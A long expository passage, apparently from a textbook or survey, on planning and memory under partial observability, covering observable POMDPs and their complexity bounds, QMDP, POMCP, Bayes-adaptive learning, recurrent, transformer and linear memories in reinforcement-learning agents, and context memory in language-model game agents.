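In the POMDP built from 3-SAT, the agent learns nothing about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation has to be at least somewhat informative. Each belief predicts some distribution of observations. They call a POMDP *observable* if, for some constant κ > 0 and any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ κ ‖b − b′‖₁

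Here Oᵀb is the distribution of observations that b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The condition requires beliefs that are far apart to predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2, and the growls in the tiger problem have κ = 0.7 while the agent is listening. κ is 0 for an office robot at one of two identical junctions, because both junctions produce the same camera image. It is also 0 in the corridor of the T-Maze, where the view is the same whatever the sign showed.

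Golowich and colleagues proved that an agent in an observable POMDP forgets a wrong starting belief. If one copy of the agent starts with the correct belief and another starts by treating all states as equally likely, the expected difference between their beliefs shrinks exponentially as both receive the same observations. So a planner can keep only a window of recent observations and actions, assume that every state was equally likely when the window began, and calculate an approximate belief from the window. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each possible window. Observability is therefore one condition that guarantees weak partial observability.

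The window has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states, the horizon and the desired accuracy. The total computing time is *quasipolynomial*, roughly n raised to the power log n, which lies between polynomial and exponential. The theorem describes how the window grows but offers little guidance on how long it must be in practice. In the proof, the difference between beliefs is multiplied by 1 − κ⁴/2⁴⁰ at each step, so for κ = 1/2 the guaranteed window is trillions of steps long, although real beliefs usually converge much faster.

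The condition is attractive partly because it doesn't restrict how the world changes. An engineer often can't alter the physics of a machine, but can add a better sensor. The condition is still demanding, because it requires at least as many possible observations as states, and every observation has to help.

Planning can stay hard even when the agent can tell any two *states* apart. Suppose a machine has four warning lights. Light 1 or 2 flashes in state A1, 3 or 4 in A2, 1 or 3 in B1, and 2 or 4 in B2. Any two of these states produce clearly different flashes. But if the machine switches at random between A1 and A2, all four lights flash equally often, and the same happens if it switches between B1 and B2. The agent could watch forever without learning whether the machine is of type A or type B. Golowich and colleagues used this kind of cancellation to hide the clauses of a 3-SAT formula,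 and showed that planning stays hard under the weaker condition.

If the agent also has to learn the model, it must collect enough experience as well as plan. Liu, Chung, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) proved that a polynomial amount of experience is enough under a similar condition, which they call "weakly revealing". Their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) avoids this by building a learning method on the short-window planner.

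### Bounds that lost their support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that their planner is close to the fastest possible. Their lower bounds on planning time, for both observable POMDPs and the weaker condition, assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. Neither algorithm improves planning for POMDPs, but the proof that planners need quasipolynomial time no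 longer works.

Much of the argument can be saved. To prove their bound, Golowich and colleagues turned a 3-SAT formula into an observable POMDP in which each observation reveals the hidden clause with probability κ. They had the agent set many variables at once, so that each trial took few steps, and repeated the trial enough times that the agent would very likely see nothing useful in at least one and fail it. For a fixed κ, the resulting POMDP has size about 2^√n, up to constants in the exponent. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in about that time, far faster than the new algorithms. Such a planner is still very unlikely to exist, though nobody has proved it impossible.

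A weaker assumption would also recover most of the original bound. For instance, if 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(n^0.9) time, the same construction shows that planning in a POMDP of size K takes at least about K^((log K)^0.8) time.

Planning under the weaker condition is NP-hard whether or not the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, because the construction makes a POMDP only polynomially larger than the formula. The PSPACE-completeness and undecidability results don't depend on ETH either.

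The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone building a planner. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input any computer could store.

### Assuming the state will soon be clear

Exact planning is slow, so people have looked for shortcuts. One of the simplest is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. The planner first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as if the agent could see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The planner then picks the action with the highest average value under the current belief b, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a). QMDP accounts for uncertainty about the present state but assumes that this uncertainty will vanish after the next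 step.

In the tiger problem with a discount of 0.95, an agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door for 10 points. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, whatever the agent believes about the tiger's location. The agent opens a door when doing so is worth more than 8.5, which requires hearing three more growls from one side than the other. This rule is optimal, but QMDP finds it by luck, because it would give listening the same value if the agent could hear nothing.

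The luck runs out if the agent has another action, "wait", which costs nothing and reveals nothing. At even odds, QMDP rates the actions as follows:

| Action | QMDP's rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.5 | 0.95 × 10, with no cost |
| Listen | 8.5 | 0.95 × 10, minus 1 |
| Open either door | −45 | half the time it is the tiger's door |

The agent waits, which leaves its belief at 0.5, so it keeps waiting forever and earns a total of 0 points. The optimal plan never uses the new action and is worth about 3.8 points with this discount. QMDP assumes the agent will learn the state whichever action it takes, so it doesn't count information as a reason to take an action that loses points.

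A related shortcut is to sample several possible worlds, solve each one with the state visible, and choose the action that does best on average. This can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agent can take 5 points now or walk on to a pair of chests, one holding 10 points and the other a trap that loses the agent 10. In each sampled world, the safe chest is visible to the planner, so walking on appears to be worth 10. But the agent will have to guess when it gets there, so walking on is worth 0 on average. Frank and Basin, who studied programs for playing bridge, called this error *strategy fusion*. The planner combines two strategies, "open the left chest" and "open the right chest", into one that the agent could follow only if it knew which world it was in. Sampling more worlds doesn't help, because the planner still solves each one with the state visible.

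These shortcuts often work well when the state becomes clear without any special effort. Acting on an estimate is optimal when a machine's state changes linearly with its commands, its noise follows a bell curve and the penalty it minimizes is quadratic. The best controller then estimates the state with a *Kalman filter* and acts as if the estimate were correct. It doesn't need information-gathering actions because its commands don't affect how uncertain the estimate will be, whereas a robot looking for a cup can reduce its uncertainty by turning its head.

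### Planning with samples: POMCP

A better way to use samples is to make the agent's plan depend only on what it will have seen. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) does this with an algorithm called POMCP, which plans while the agent is acting and searches only situations that could follow from the current one. Instead of tables of probabilities for T and O, it needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

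POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sample states called *particles*. In the tiger problem, it might start with 1,000 particles, 500 with the tiger on the left and 500 with it on the right. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. POMCP runs the simulator on the particles and keeps those that also produce a growl on the left, which would be about 425 of the first group and 75 of the second. About 85% of the remaining particles have the tiger on the left, so this filtering gives the correct belief without a formula.

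To choose an action, POMCP builds a tree in which each node stands for a possible future history. It repeats the following steps until time runs out:

1. It picks a random particle as the true state for this simulation.
2. At each history h already in the tree, it picks the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average total reward from past simulations that took action a there, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
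3. The simulator returns an observation, which determines the next node.
4. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, POMCP adds one node for it and plays on from there with a simple policy, such as random moves.
5. It uses the total reward to update the averages at every node it passed through.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree. After the real observation arrives, POMCP moves to the matching node and discards the rest of the tree. The particles that passed through this node during the search become the new belief.

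This avoids strategy fusion because all simulations that reach the same history share a node. In the chest example, simulations with a safe left chest and those with a safe right chest would reach the same node. Each chest's average value there would be about 0, so POMCP would learn to take the 5 points. Silver and Veness proved that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief is correct and c is suitable.

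Silver and Veness tested POMCP on two games with hidden state and on Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Their version of Battleship has about 10¹⁸ states, and PocMan, their partially observable Pac-Man, has about 10⁵⁶. The player in PocMan receives only ten bits at each step, which show whether ghosts can be seen or heard, whether there are walls alongside and whether food is nearby. They compared POMCP with a simpler planner that tracked the belief in the same way but built no search tree and only played out random games after each possible next action.

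| Task | States | Average score without the tree | Average score with POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 8.7 | 20.0 |
| Rocksample, 15 rocks | about 7.4 million | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| PocMan | about 10⁵⁶ | 130 | 260 |
| PocMan, with hints about good moves | about 10⁵⁶ | 230 | over 300 |

The Rocksample scores are discounted and were also obtained with hints. On the 11-rock version, POMCP needed 4 seconds of planning per move to match SARSOP, a leading planner that had planned for about 1,000 seconds in advance. SARSOP also had a description of the problem that split the state into convenient parts, which POMCP did not have.

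In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships on average more than 50 moves sooner than random firing, and more than 25 moves sooner than random firing that skipped squares where no ship could be. The simpler planner, which has no tree, did nearly as well, so most of the improvement must have come from tracking where the ships could be. The tree helped little, Silver and Veness explain, because the available shots differ only slightly in value, while the outcome of each simulated game varies a lot. The tree mattered much more in PocMan, where it doubled the score when the planner had no hints.

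Both games were well suited to POMCP. The simulator was the game itself, so the model was perfect, and there were so few possible observations that simulated ones could match the real one. Even so, matching particles can run out over a long game. Silver and Veness handled this by adding slightly altered copies of particles, for instance with two ships swapped or a ghost moved. They wrote these alterations by hand for each game.

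A robot's sensors cause a more serious problem. If a sensor measures distance to a thousandth of a millimetre, practically no simulated reading will match the real one exactly, so POMCP would reject almost every particle. Inside the tree, each simulated reading would create a new node with only one particle in it, and the planner would act as if the next reading would reveal the state, as QMDP does. A later planner, POMCPOW, limits the number of new readings it considers at each node and reuses earlier ones. It keeps particles that don't match exactly and weights each by how probable the reading would be in that particle's state.

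Another successor, DESPOT, limits how many possible futures the planner explores. It chooses a fixed number of random scenarios in advance and builds a tree of only what could happen in them. A plan can fit these scenarios too closely and do poorly in others, so DESPOT also penalises complicated plans. Both planners still depend on a simulator that closely matches the real system.

### Unknown rules as hidden state

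Planning under uncertainty can also help an agent that does not know the rules. In a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, the full state is a pair (s, θ). The agent can see the ordinary state s but not the rules θ. If it is unsure how likely each outcome of an action is, it can represent its belief about θ simply by counting how often each outcome has happened.

Exploration then needs no special treatment, because trying an unfamiliar action is another way to gather information. Suppose a game has two levers. The agent knows that the first pays 1 point with probability 0.55. The second pays 1 point with an unknown probability, and the agent considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, for an average of 0.5. With only one pull left, the agent should choose the first lever.

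With two pulls left, the agent should try the second lever, which it expects to yield 0.5 points. Half the time the lever yields a point, which raises the agent's estimate for it to 2/3, so the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the agent switches to the first lever and expects 0.55. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108, slightly more than the 1.1 it would expect from pulling the first lever twice. With three pulls, the difference grows to 1.725 against 1.65. The agent experiments more when it has more pulls left to use what it learns, and it stops when it expects the information to gain fewer points than it would give up by experimenting.

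Lambrechts makes a similar connection for agents that face many different tasks. If the agent doesn't know which task it has been given, the task is part of the hidden state, and generalising well to all the tasks is the same problem as acting optimally under partial observability.

The planning problem can become enormous, since there are infinitely many possible tables of counts. But if only two sets of rules are possible, the belief about them is a single number, and Golowich and colleagues note that standard methods then work well. Their guarantee for observable POMDPs doesn't cover unknown rules, because two beliefs that agree on s but disagree on θ predict the same immediate observation, which makes κ 0. The agent can learn about the rules only by watching how the world changes over several steps.

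The agent also has to give the true rules some probability from the start, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence. For a game with a known set of possible rules, a designer can list them all. But a robot might start with a belief that covers every plausible level of floor friction, and then step on a loose rug that slides with its foot. No value of friction describes that, so the robot will settle on whichever one fits its slips least badly.

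## Memory in agents trained by reinforcement learning

A planner can keep a belief about the hidden state because it has a model of its world. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually starts without a model, so it has to learn what to remember from its history, often guided only by its rewards.

### Learning what to keep

The simplest learned memory is a list of numbers that a neural network updates at every step:

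mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The agent chooses its action based on the list mₜ, which has a fixed length, often between a hundred and a few thousand numbers. The function f has the same weights at every step. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that the belief update has this same form. A network could therefore learn to update a belief, but it does not have to.

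To train such a network, the computer treats an episode as one long chain of copies of f and measures an error at some later step, such as the difference between the predicted and actual rewards. It then works backwards through the chain to calculate how a small change to the weights at each earlier step would have changed that error.

The calculation becomes unreliable over many steps. Suppose the memory is a single number that the network multiplies by w at each step. An observation's effect on an error 100 steps later is then multiplied by w¹⁰⁰. This factor is about 0.00003 if w is 0.9, so the network learns almost nothing from the error, and about 14,000 if w is 1.1, which makes training unstable. *Long short-term memory* (LSTM) networks, which date from 1997, and the simpler *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) reduce this problem with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recalculated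 at each step, that sets how much of a stored value to keep. A gate close to 1 preserves the stored value and the training signal. To save computation, researchers often work back only a fixed number of steps from each error, so the network can't learn from that error what it should have stored earlier.

Reward gives an agent little information about what to store in memory. In the T-Maze, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end, and only that final turn earns a reward that depends on memory. Early in training, the agent turns at random and is right half the time, whether or not its memory contains any trace of the sign. A faint trace that happens to favor the correct turn raises the average reward only slightly, so the agent needs many episodes to detect the benefit. A language model, by contrast, gets an error signal for every word it predicts.

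The agent also has to reach the junction before it can learn anything there. Lambrechts and colleagues wanted to study memory separately from this problem, so they made half of their agent's random moves go towards the junction. An agent that makes only these random moves crosses a 50-step corridor in about 150 steps on average, compared with about 5,000 if all four directions were equally likely.

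### Recurrent networks, transformers and linear memories

A *transformer* stores past observations, up to some maximum number, instead of compressing them into one list. At each step it compares the current observation with every stored one and averages the stored ones, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. The training signal can pass directly from a decision to an observation made a thousand steps earlier. But each stored observation adds a comparison to every later step, so an episode of 1,500 steps requires more than a million comparisons in each layer that makes them.

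*Linear recurrent* models, which include most *state-space models*, go back to a fixed-length memory but simplify the update to mₜ = A mₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, where xₜ contains the new observation and the last action. The advantage is faster training. If the memory is one number and A is λ, two steps in a row give

m₂ = λ² m₀ + λB x₁ + B x₂

which is again a multiple of the old memory plus something new. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which processes 1,024 steps in 10 rounds. An LSTM has to process them one after another.

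The tiger problem shows why such a simple update can be enough. The agent can count growls by adding 1 for each growl on the left and subtracting 1 for each growl on the right, which is a linear memory with λ = 1. If the tiger sometimes changed sides, old growls should count for less, and a λ slightly below 1 would work better. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument, connecting linear memories to an established method for tracking a slowly changing state.

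| Memory | Work per step while acting | Training on a long episode | Reach into the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM, GRU) | constant | one step after another | no fixed limit, but old information tends to fade |
| Transformer | grows with the number of stored observations | all steps at once, with work that grows as the square of the length | exact inside the window, nothing beyond it |
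| Linear recurrent (LRU, Mamba) | constant | many steps at once, with work roughly proportional to the length | no fixed limit, but fades at a rate set in training |

A small change in λ greatly changes how long an observation lasts in memory. With λ = 0.99, an observation keeps less than 1% of its original weight after 500 steps, while with λ = 0.999 it keeps about 61%. Some newer models, such as Mamba, calculate the rate of fading from the current input, so they can keep one observation for a long time and quickly discard another.

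### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent that fails a memory task may have forgotten something, or it may never have learned which of its actions earned the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) separates these two problems. A task's *memory length* is the number of recent observations that an agent needs. Its *credit assignment length* is the number of steps it takes for the best action to yield more total reward than any other action.

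The "passive" T-Maze tests memory without long-term credit assignment. The agent sees a sign at the start and has to remember it for the whole episode. It receives a small penalty at every step on which it is behind schedule for the junction, so it finds out immediately if a move along the corridor was wrong, and the credit assignment length is 1. In the Umbrella Length task, the agent needs credit assignment but not memory. It sees a weather forecast, decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, and finds out only at the end whether it chose well. Every observation shows the forecast and whether the agent has the umbrella, so the agent has nothing to remember.

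Ni and colleagues trained LSTM and transformer agents and gave the transformers the whole episode as context. The transformers solved the passive T-Maze at every length tried, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored lower than a memoryless agent could by guessing.

The "active" version moves the sign one step behind the starting position, so the agent has to begin by stepping away from the junction. This step doesn't affect its reward until the final turn. Both kinds of agent failed this version at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure to credit assignment, since the transformers could remember for much longer than 250 steps and did reach the junction. The agent also gains nothing from visiting the sign until it learns to use it at the junction, and it can't learn this if it rarely visits the sign. The priest who knows the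 good exit in Baisero's maze presents the same difficulty.

Transformers assigned credit better than LSTMs over medium distances of about 100 steps, and adding layers helped. But four layers were no better than two, and adding layers did not solve the longer tasks. On simulated walking robots that hid either positions or speeds, where a few recent readings are enough to infer the hidden values, most of the transformers needed more experience than LSTMs to reach the same performance.

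The passive T-Maze may also make transformers look better at remembering than they are. In a similar task with images, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then has to choose the door of the same colour. When it had to remember the colour for more than 120 steps, the transformers chose correctly slightly more often than the LSTMs, but both stayed close to the one-in-three success rate of random guessing. The transformers got higher total rewards mainly by collecting more apples. As the episodes got longer, the apples made up more of the total reward, so the agent had less to gain from remembering the colour.

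### Recurrent game players, 2015 to 2019

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested DRQN, a recurrent network, on flickering Atari games. They trained it on ten-step extracts from games it had already played, each starting at a random point with the network's memory set to zero. They recognised that this made it hard for the network to learn anything that depended on a longer stretch. When they replayed whole episodes instead and carried the memory forward, the network performed about as well, which is not surprising for games in which four frames show nearly everything.

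A more careful solution is to save the contents of the memory along with each extract. But an older version of the network produced those contents, and the same numbers may have a different meaning for the current version. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studied these stale memories and introduced an agent called R2D2 to deal with them. R2D2 starts from the saved memory and updates it by running the current network over some steps before the part it will learn from. This works if the effects of a wrong starting memory die away, as the effects of a wrong belief do in an observable POMDP. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. Since little is hidden in those games, this was better evidence for the training method than for long memory.

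Games with fog of war made memory more important. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in 2019, used one LSTM for each of its five characters. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the model's parameters. The system acted 7.5 times a second, so an average 40-minute game lasted about 18,000 steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that training propagated gradients back through only 16 of these steps, or 2.1 seconds of play.

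Two things help explain how OpenAI Five could play long games when training could directly improve only what its LSTM stored over 2.1 seconds. First, it discounted future rewards slowly, with a typical horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes, and learned to estimate how likely each situation was to lead to them. It could therefore learn that an action was good from the situation a second later, without waiting for the end of the game. Second, the LSTM carried its memory forward for the whole game. A fact that was useful straight away, such as an enemy's last known position, had a good chance of staying in memory, but the sign in a long T-Maze would not, because the agent can't use it until the junction.

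AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, also had an LSTM at its core. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. According to DeepMind (2019), it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players, so it could not see through the fog of war, although its training had also used information about the opponent's side. Both systems show that a learned memory can support expert play when much of the map is hidden. Their victories don't show how far back the memory reached, since a player can see much of what matters by sending a unit to look.

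### Memory trained by prediction

An agent can get a much richer training signal by predicting what it will see. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and then practises inside it. The model's memory has two parts:

1. A recurrent network updates hₜ from hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action, before the agent sees the new image.
2. A second network combines hₜ with the new image to produce zₜ.

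A third network predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the zₜ computed from the image. The model is also trained to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from hₜ and zₜ, so it learns from every image, even when the reward is zero for thousands of steps. DreamerV3 practises on imagined sequences, in which the predicted zₜ takes the place of real images.

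This resembles a belief update. The first part predicts the next state from the last action, and the second corrects the prediction using the observation. In theory, a memory that correctly predicts all future observations and rewards, whatever the agent does, is as good as a belief. DreamerV3's memory is an approximation because the agent samples one value of zₜ at a time, its networks have limited capacity, and training it to reconstruct images gives more weight to whatever covers many pixels. Training could therefore give less weight to a small key on the floor than to the wallpaper.

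DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Each new game generates a different landscape, most of it out of view, and the player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig. This takes experienced humans about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally and suggests that its recurrent memory may not last long enough. That is plausible, but the effect of short memory is hard to separate from the difficulty of credit assignment, since diamonds come only at the end of a long series of steps.

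Its successor, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings, about 2,500 hours of human play, without practising in the game. The paper gives robots as the reason for this restriction. Letting a half-trained policy control a physical machine can be dangerous, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt.

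### Is a learned memory a belief?

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks learn something like a belief even when they aren't trained to. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate future reward in problems with known T and O, which let them calculate or approximate the correct belief. They then estimated the *mutual information* between each network's memory and the correct belief, which is the number of bits of information the memory provides about that belief.

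In a T-Maze with a 50-step corridor, mutual information and scores rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with fewer than 5 bits achieved the maximum score. The same pattern appeared when the agent's moves were unreliable and in a task where the agent crosses a mountain knowing only its approximate altitude, but the correlations were weaker, mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

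The sign accounts for 1 of those 6.67 bits, and the agent's position among 51 squares accounts for the other 5.67. The agent can play perfectly without knowing its position, by remembering the sign and walking until it sees the junction. But the networks were learning to estimate discounted future reward, which depends on how many steps remain. A network that stored the exact position but had lost the sign would hold more than 5 bits, and the agent would still have to guess at the junction. The total is therefore a rough guide to whether a network has stored the information the agent needs to act.

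Lambrechts and colleagues also tested what the networks discard by including in the observation randomly drifting numbers that had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' memory held more and more information about the relevant parts of the state and less and less about the irrelevant numbers. Both trends continued long after the agents had learned to play optimally. The learned memory therefore keeps roughly the part of the belief that matters for reward, so it requires fewer resources than a full belief but is less flexible. If a robot's task changes, its memory may already have dropped something that the new task needs.

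As the agents' actions became more random than usual, their memories contained less information about the belief, but still contained some even when the actions were completely random. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the network uses this information, or uses it correctly.

### The same game with and without hidden state

POPGym Arcade, by Wang and colleagues, is a benchmark for testing how networks use their memories. It has ten games at three levels of difficulty, and each comes in a visible and a hidden version with the same rules and rewards. Visible Battleship, for example, shows all past hits and misses, while hidden Battleship shows only the result for the square under the cursor. An agent that remembered every screen could reconstruct the visible version.

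Wang and colleagues use these pairs to define two measures:

- The *Observability Gap* is a memory agent's score on the visible version minus its score on the hidden version.
- The *Memory Bias* is the memory agent's score on the visible version minus the score of an agent without memory on the same version.

A memory agent's score on the hidden game therefore equals the memoryless agent's score on the visible game, plus the Memory Bias, minus the Observability Gap. The examples below compare an agent without memory to one with an LRU, a linear recurrent model, at the hardest level.

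| Game | No memory, visible | LRU, visible | LRU, hidden | Memory Bias | Observability Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Navigator (finding a way across a map) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Battleship | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Tetris | −0.57 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.41 | 0.00 |

The LRU solved the memory problem in CartPole, where the agent without memory fell to 0.31 on the hidden version. In Navigator, it had trouble remembering the map. In Tetris, adding the LRU made the agent much worse even when it could see everything. It played equally badly in both versions, so the zero gap isn't evidence that it remembered well. In Battleship, the LRU scored higher when the screen showed less, so something about the visible version must have made it harder to learn.

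Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of memory, all of which had a negative Memory Bias on average. Two of them, GDN and MinGRU, scored almost the same on the hidden games, at 0.469 and 0.471, but GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's and its bias was 0.091 worse. GDN was better at recovering the hidden state but harder to train in other ways, a difference that is not visible from the scores alone. In experiments on Battleship and Minesweeper, storing more numbers in memory tended to reduce the gap, while too many memory layers made the bias worse.

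### Old observations that disturb later decisions

In the visible games, the current screen contains everything that matters for future reward. Earlier screens should therefore have no effect on the agent's estimate of that reward. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating how much the estimate would change if each pixel of each earlier screen changed slightly. They then divided each episode into thirds and added up the effects.

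Screens from the first two thirds of the episode substantially influenced the final estimates for every memory and game. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing*. It happened even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory, so they could have learned to ignore the past. The same pattern appeared with three different training algorithms, and when the network had to predict only the next reward.

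Smearing may do no harm in familiar situations. Successive screens are closely related, so a network can estimate the value of the current screen partly from earlier ones and still be right, as long as the earlier screens resemble those in training. Wang and colleagues say they have not proved that smearing causes the poor scores on visible games.

Memory becomes a problem when an agent encounters something unfamiliar. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took recorded episodes, added noise to a single screen and let the network process the rest normally. The disturbance stayed in the memory and changed the agent's preferred action many steps later, up to 100 in CartPole. In another experiment, they shuffled the first few screens, which also changed later decisions, including those of a transformer. Each screen was familiar and only the order was new, so the fault had to lie in the memory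 and not in the part of the network that processes images.

When the current screen determines the state, a correct belief contains no trace of an earlier bad screen. Even when the state is partly hidden, beliefs in an observable POMDP recover quickly from a mistake. Learned memories have no such guarantee, because training corrects them only on the histories the agent encounters.

Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent network coped with flicker it had not met in training better than a network given stacked frames did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' results. Hausknecht and Stone measured the total score under blank screens, whereas Wang and colleagues measured changes in individual decisions after noisy or shuffled screens. A blank screen may add little to the memory, while a noisy one can add something false. A changed decision also doesn't always lower the score.

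Robot sensors often produce strange readings, for example when sunlight floods a camera or a person walks past with a mirror. A controller without memory may make one bad decision and recover with the next clear image, but a recurrent controller may keep acting on the false information. If it takes 50 readings a second and a bad one affects it for 100 steps, the effect lasts two seconds, and a car in town can travel about 25 metres in that time. An engineer also can't tell what went wrong from the current image, because the bad reading came earlier.

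The possible remedies all have drawbacks. Training with corrupted readings helps only with the kinds of corruption included. Clearing the memory removes everything useful along with the bad reading. A fixed window limits how long the disturbance can last, but also how far back the robot can remember. Wang and colleagues did not test robots, or agents such as DreamerV3 that learn a world model. They suggest that learning to predict the next state might reduce the problem.

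### Which memory works best

No memory architecture has performed best across recent tests. The LRU had the best overall score in POPGym Arcade, though Wang and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking. The transformers they tested did badly on many of the games, unlike those of Ni and colleagues, which had the whole episode as context.

*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared several memories within one agent, called RISE, on five Atari games. The old LSTM got the best scores and was among the fastest. Transformers and Mamba scored slightly worse and took longer. Fast and Forgetful Memory came last, even though it was designed specifically for reinforcement learning (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*). RISE used sequences of 160 steps, which hardly tested the transformer's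 main strength, handling long sequences. Language models commonly process tens of thousands of words at once. The LSTM did well here after failing in the long T-Maze and struggling in the 50-step maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, so a memory's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

Most of these tests also measure only whether an agent can retain a fact, but facts in the real world change. A delivery robot that remembers a locked door has to update that memory when somebody unlocks it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents must keep rewriting what they remember. Classic recurrent networks did better than transformers, and better than newer structured memories, which succeeded only under narrow conditions. A likely reason is that the gates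 in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, can erase an old value when a new one arrives, whereas a transformer keeps both observations and has to learn which one still holds.

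## Memory in language-model agents that play games

A large language model can play a game it wasn't trained on, as long as it receives a description of each situation in text or images. Its weights usually stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about the game has to be in the input for its next decision. That input comes from the *harness*, the software that gives the model observations, carries out its actions and stores its memory.

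### Where the memory is

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. On each turn, the harness sends it the earlier conversation and a new observation. The model typically writes private reasoning, then a visible reply containing its next action. The whole history of a short game fits in the window, but when a game runs too long for that, the harness needs a rule for what to keep.

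| Form of memory | What it keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated context | the most recent turns, word for word | older turns disappear |
| Retained reasoning | the model's private reasoning from earlier turns | it fills the window faster, and old mistakes stay too |
| Compaction | a summary of older turns, usually by the model itself | the summary omits something that matters later |
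| Written notes | whatever the model chooses to write down | the right note is missing, wrong or never read |
| Searchable log | the complete record, outside the window | the model doesn't know what to search for |
| Program that models the game | the rules, as code that predicts what will happen | the code is wrong about situations not yet seen |

In theory, losing old reasoning is less serious than losing old turns. If the harness deletes the reasoning but keeps every observation and action, the model still has all the evidence and could reach the same conclusions again, much as an agent can recompute its belief from its history. Deleting old turns removes the evidence, though that may not matter if the agent can observe it again.

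*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested agents on short artificial tasks in which they see a fact early on and need it much later to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's low-cost model GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness kept only the last 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the fact fell outside them, the model chose correctly in 15 of 200, about as often as by guessing. When it could look the fact up again by taking an extra step, it did so and got all 200 right. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it scored zero without the fact because it didn't choose any option.

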